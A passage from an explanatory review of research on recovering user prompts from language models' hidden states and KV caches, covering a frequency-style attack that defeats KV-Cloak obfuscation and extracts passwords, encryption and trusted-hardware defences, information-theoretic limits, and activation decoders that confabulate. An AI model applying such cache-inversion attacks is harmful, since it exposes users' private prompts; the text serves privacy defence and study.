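The attack recovered every token in every complete block of 3,000 real chatbot prompts, in all thirteen configurations of the eleven models tested. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, though Yi and colleagues ran only the first layer of the largest. Recovery was just as complete with caches from a running server, and when KV-Cloak merged the column transform into the model's weights. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the weakness.

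The attack works only if the attacker can submit text and read the protected caches of both their own prompt and the victim's, and if KV-Cloak used the same secrets for both. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services meet these conditions. The attack also depends on the first layer, where a value identifies its token, and on KV-Cloak using a restricted kind of rotation for *M*. A single repeated token couldn't determine a general rotation, which has too many unknowns.

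The attack recovers which tokens each block contains but not their order. Yi and colleagues used a language model to arrange them, which put 28.6% of the tokens in the right place and restored only one of 602 prompts completely. The reconstructed prompts had an average embedding similarity to the originals of 0.947, where 1 is perfect, but random order within blocks already scored 0.817.

An attacker who recovers a request's tokens without their order can still learn a secret it contains. In a test on 100 invented requests, each containing a password, card number or similar private value, the attacker knew the surrounding text and had a list of 100 possible values. The recovered tokens identified the right value in 95 cases and narrowed the options to two in the other five. Choosing from a list is much easier than recovering an unknown password, but an operator could do something similar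 with a list of known patients.

Changing the secrets stops the attacker from reusing what they learned. When Yi and colleagues changed the secrets, recovery fell to 0.4%, but a new probe under the new secrets restored it to 100%. They therefore recommend using each set of secrets for only one owner and one request. They also warn that a modified scheme that stops this attack may still be insecure, and propose replacing obfuscation with encryption.

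Other schemes apply secret transforms to the whole computation. STIP, for example, shuffles the weights and the embeddings together. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) continues this line of work and cites research on cracking substitution ciphers. That research is relevant because a fixed secret transform can turn the same token into the same vector every time. An attacker who doesn't know which vector stands for "the" can still count how often each vector appears, much as codebreakers count letters. Yi and colleagues describe several other recent attacks on schemes that mask weights or activations. These attacks also exploit secrets that stay the same between requests.

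### Encryption and trusted hardware

Encryption doesn't depend on the attacker failing to recognise a state. A service can encrypt its stored caches, but with ordinary encryption it has to decrypt them before the model can use them. Protecting the prompt during computation requires either special cryptography or hardware that stops the machine's operator from reading it.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Slowdown |
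|---|---|---|---|
| VeilKV | Stored caches | Anyone who can read the storage | 3 to 17 times KV-Cloak's time to protect a cache |
| Secure multi-party computation | The prompt and its activations | Each party, if they don't pool their shares | Thousands of times slower than ordinary inference |
| Homomorphic encryption | The prompt and its activations | The server | Too slow to deploy, according to Dong and colleagues |
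| Trusted hardware | Data in protected memory | The machine's operator | Dong and colleagues give no figure |

Yi and colleagues propose VeilKV as a replacement for KV-Cloak. It encrypts the cache and ties each private part to its owner, request and key version. A public opening shared by many prompts needs to be stored only once. VeilKV also checks the data for tampering, and it rejected all 493,640 attempts. In two models running on a real server, the restored caches gave exactly the same predictions as unprotected ones.

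For Llama-3.1-8B, VeilKV took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache, depending on the prompt's length, compared with 32 to 33 for KV-Cloak. Restoring the cache took VeilKV 37 to 494 milliseconds and KV-Cloak 50 to 52, so VeilKV was faster at restoring only for short prompts. Most of the extra time comes from encrypting on the CPU and moving data to and from the GPU. The software that decrypts the cache must be trustworthy, because it handles the keys and values unencrypted.

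Secure multi-party computation splits every number into random-looking shares. For example, one party might hold 12 and another −5, which add up to 7. To multiply by a weight of 3, each party multiplies its own share, giving 36 and −15, which add up to 21. Neither party learns the original number. ReLU can't be applied to each share separately, because that gives 12 and 0, which add up to 12 instead of 7. The parties need a much longer exchange for such functions, which accounts for much of the delay.

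Some schemes replace the difficult functions with simpler ones. MPCFormer uses quadratic approximations of GELU and softmax, but this makes the model's answers noticeably worse, even after retraining. Puma approximates GELU more closely with several polynomials, but this takes more computation. It reportedly runs LLaMA-7B in five minutes. Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute directly on encrypted numbers, so it doesn't rely on several parties keeping their data separate.

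Dong and colleagues recommend trusted hardware as the protection services can adopt immediately. AMD's processors and Nvidia's H100 graphics cards can run a model inside a protected environment that the cloud provider's staff and software can't read. The user must trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside that environment. Any cache that leaves protected memory still needs encryption, and the hardware may still give off measurable signals. The electromagnetic and power measurements described earlier came from ordinary devices, but Dong and colleagues still suggest adding obfuscation inside the protected environment to make attacks that use these signals harder.

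## What does inversion show about the information a layer keeps?

An exact inversion proves that a layer's activations still determine the input. But researchers who study how networks reach their answers usually want to know which parts of the input the rest of the network uses. A layer can contain information that is very hard to extract, as well as information that is easy to extract but has no effect on the output.

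### Present, readable and used

Information theory measures what is present. The entropy $H(X)$ of an input is roughly the average number of bits needed to specify it. The mutual information between the input $X$ and the activations $T$ is

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X\mid T)$$

where $H(X\mid T)$ is the uncertainty about the input that remains once someone knows the activations. If the layer is injective, no uncertainty remains, so the activations keep all of the input's entropy.

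In the earlier two-token example, the four possible prompts have an entropy of 2 bits if equally likely. The row (2, 1) gives each prompt a different output from 0 to 3, which keeps both bits. The row (1, 1) gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same output, so it keeps only 1.5 bits.

The injectivity theorem covers untrained transformers as well as trained ones, so by this measure a model with random weights keeps as much of a prompt as a trained model does. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from activations) or an inversion method fails, the activations still contain the information. That is correct, except for information lost to rounding. But if the activations always contain the whole prompt, we can infer almost nothing from that about what a particular model has learned.

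A code without collisions can also be hard to read. The row (2, 1) fully preserves both tokens, since the first token is 1 when the output is at least 2 and the second is 1 when the output is odd. But a linear decoder, which can only multiply the output by a number and add a constant, explains 80% of the variance in the first token and only 20% in the second.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on the decoder. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that someone can use. The usable information that the activations contain about a property $Y$ is

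$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T)$$

Each term is the lowest average value of $-\log p$ that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the true answer. The predictor receives the activations only in the second term. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the result is the variance that linear regression explains.

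Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with RSA encryption. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the message from the encrypted text, so the message and the encrypted text have the same mutual information with any fact in the message. But the encrypted text is almost useless to a language model. Decrypting it therefore creates usable information, even though no computation can increase mutual information. Similarly, a later layer can't contain more information about the prompt than an earlier one, but it can make some of that information easier to read.

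In the cache-translation tests by Kvedaras and Rasymas, for example, the first model's cache contained the access codes all along, but the second model could rarely repeat them until a lookup turned the cache back into tokens.

Information that is easy to read from a layer may still be irrelevant to the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states identified almost every attribute of the scene nearly perfectly, including the colours of objects in the background. The sphere's material and size could be read even from the scores of the most likely next tokens. The researchers note that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. A general-purpose model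 may keep details because a later question could be about them.

### Do networks compress their inputs?

According to the information-bottleneck theory of deep learning, networks learn by discarding whatever doesn't help them predict the answer. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on small networks that sorted 4,096 equally likely 12-bit patterns into two classes. The mutual information between each hidden layer and the input first rose, then slowly fell for most of training. They believed that this compression largely explained why deep networks work as well on new data as on their training examples.

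In exact arithmetic, however, the mutual information couldn't have fallen. The hidden layers used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1 that never gives two inputs the same output. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that such a network gives all 4,096 patterns different activations for almost any weights, even where its layers get narrower. The mutual information therefore stays at 12 bits throughout training, and it would be infinite for inputs that vary continuously.

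The fall came from how Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby binned the activations. They divided the range of each activation into 30 equal intervals and treated all values within an interval as the same. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 3 and 4. With a weight of 0.1, tanh gives about 0.291 and 0.380, which lie in different intervals. With a weight of 1, it gives about 0.995 and 0.999, which lie in the same one. As weights grow during training, more activations approach the ends of the range and the binned estimate falls, even though the activations still differ.

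Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, calculated that when a single tanh neuron has very large weights, the estimate of the information it keeps about its input drops to about one bit, which is the input's sign. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, the estimate rose throughout training. They also found networks that worked well on new data without compressing their inputs. But when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, hidden layers lost information about that part, even as their information about the whole input increased.

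Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and produced a ReLU network that did compress. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values, so they could compute the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in the tanh network compressed, and none did with ReLU. Networks with many neurons per layer lost no information even at this low precision, so the result gives little reason to expect much compression in large models.

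Goldfeld and colleagues instead added random noise to every hidden neuron, which also makes the mutual information finite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, stresses that this noise is part of the network, whereas earlier researchers had added noise or bins only to take a measurement. A digit classifier was about as accurate with a little noise, making 51 errors at a noise level of 0.1 and 50 without noise. In some of these networks the mutual information did fall during training, because inputs of the same class produced increasingly similar activations, which the noise made hard to tell apart.

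Binning detects the same clustering, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured a real effect but misinterpreted it. Clustering matters to an attacker only if the stolen activations are noisy or rounded.

A measure based on a decoder avoids infinite values and arbitrary bins. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a small patch of each convolutional layer's input from the layer's output for that patch. In seven of nine image classifiers, the decoder recovered about 100% of the variance at the first layer and between 10% and 40% at the last, counting only layers with filters larger than one pixel.

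Recovery depended more consistently on how many dimensions the patches varied in, relative to the number of filters, than on depth. Layers with more filters than dimensions allowed nearly full recovery at any depth. Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced the trained filters with random ones to separate the effects of training and architecture. Training raised recovery in some networks and lowered it in others, which doesn't fit a general tendency to compress. Larger decoders recovered more from the narrow layers, so the linear results are lower bounds.

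### What similar activations have in common

The exact preimage of a transformer's hidden state usually contains a single prompt, which says little about what the state represents. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore study approximate preimages. For an activation $z$, this is the set of inputs

$$\{x : D(f(x), z) \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces, $D$ measures distance, and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.1, or 10% of the length of $z$. Inputs in this set differ only in details that hardly affect the activation. If the set contains "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" but no sentences about anyone else, the activation mainly represents the subject of the sentence.

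Huang and colleagues find such inputs by training a decoder to generate candidates from the activation. They run each candidate through the original model and discard it if its activation is too far from the original one. This check removes wrong candidates but can't reveal inputs that the decoder failed to generate. If the decoder never produced sentences about Mary, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the activation rules them out. Huang and colleagues therefore list all the possible inputs in one experiment and construct counterexamples to test their interpretations.

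One of their models counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. For an input with three g's, they followed the approximate preimage through the network:

| Activation | What similar inputs share | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Target letter, after the first attention step | The letter "g" | The count, to some extent |
| Target letter, after the first feed-forward step | The letter "g" and a count of three | The other letters |
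| Colon, in the second layer | A count of three | The target letter |

By the last row, the model no longer needs the identity of the letter it counted. The activation still holds some information about the letter, since with a small enough ε the set would contain only inputs with the letter "g". Huang and colleagues choose ε so that the inputs in the set share a recognisable concept, which makes the result partly a matter of judgement.

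Small differences between activations can also affect later layers. Before the feed-forward step, some inputs with four g's were closer to the original than another input with three. Afterwards they were much further away, so the feed-forward step must have used a difference that was barely visible before it. An approximate preimage therefore shows what an activation represents strongly, but later layers may also use information that the activation represents weakly.

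Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find out what the model uses, replacing activations with those from an input that differed in one letter. Replacing the first attention step's output at the target letter accounted for the entire change in the answer. Replacing the colon's activation as well had almost no further effect, which confirmed that the count reached the answer by the path in the table.

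Another small model added three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. Approximate preimages showed that the state from which it predicted the first digit of the answer represented the hundreds digits and the carry from the tens, but not reliably the carry from the ones. That carry can affect the first digit. In 362 + 438, for example, the tens add up to 10, and so carry into the hundreds, only when the carry from the ones is included. Huang and colleagues traced all of the model's mistakes to this gap. By the injectivity theorem, that state should still have identified the whole sum, so the model had the information it needed but didn't use it.

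### When the decoder supplies the answer

More recent methods train a language model to describe activations in words. An activation oracle, for example, takes another model's hidden states and answers questions about them. If the original prompt mentions Japan and the oracle correctly answers "yen" when asked about the currency, it may have read "yen" from the other model's activations, or it may have recovered only the word "Japan" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this "text-inversion confound" as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

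Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether decoders reveal anything about a model beyond its input by taking the activations away. Given only the prompt's text, Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% of factual questions correctly, the same share as a version trained to read activations. Ministral-8B answered 68% correctly without activations and 61% with them. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the text from Llama's activations and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. On questions about currencies, it scored 82%, while the version that read activations directly scored 79%. Tests that a model can pass this well without reading activations can't show that a decoder reveals more than the input. When the decoder's training had given it facts that the model it was reading lacked, it often reported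 those facts.

A decoder can also invent parts of the input. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation and a second tries to reconstruct it from the description. In all three models they trained, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved, even though one might expect rewarding accurate reconstruction to discourage invention.

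In four such systems released by Anthropic, between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the original text or contradicted it. The descriptions were still informative, since a separate language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example from Lek and colleagues' own training runs, the text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text gave a real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis" and other inventions.

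As with the recoloured apple, researchers can test whether a detail comes from the activation by changing that detail in the original input. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share a topic and all their words. If the descriptions of their activations lead a reader to the same answer about who lent the book, neither description contains that detail. In Lek and colleagues' test, the correct answer was at first about two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. After a few hundred training steps, it was about three to eleven times as probable, so the descriptions had become more informative, though they had also become less reliable.

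*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answers don't indicate how certain they are, so readers of a single description get little warning that it may be wrong.

### Are stored hidden states personal data?

Nikolaou and colleagues also argue from their results that systems that store or transmit hidden states, which they call "the prompt in disguise", should be subject to the same data-protection obligations as systems that handle the raw text. They contrast this with a 2024 paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, which argued that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations.

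The two positions don't conflict, because weights combine the effects of a vast number of training texts, whereas a hidden state comes from one prompt. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board took a more cautious view of weights than Hamburg did, stating that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. Its opinion, like Hamburg's, was about models and not the hidden states they compute for users.

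Injectivity alone is weak support for the legal argument, because it doesn't show how hard recovery is. European law asks whether someone could identify a person by means that are reasonably likely to be used, taking cost and technology into account. The evidence is strong for the states at every position, since anyone with the weights can recover short prompts from them exactly and with little computation. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that GPT-2's last-layer states are as sensitive as the original text. Nikolaou and colleagues extend this to any system that stores hidden states. That goes too far for a single last-token state, because nobody has yet shown how to recover long prompts from one both exactly and efficiently.

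But personal data doesn't have to be verbatim text. Fu and colleagues' classifier identified a person's private condition from a small part of a recurrent state without reconstructing the prompt, and a fact like that can be personal data on its own. So there is a case for protecting a last-token state even if it can't be inverted exactly. Where exact inversion works, a company that deletes a user's prompt but keeps the prompt's per-position states still has the text in recoverable form.
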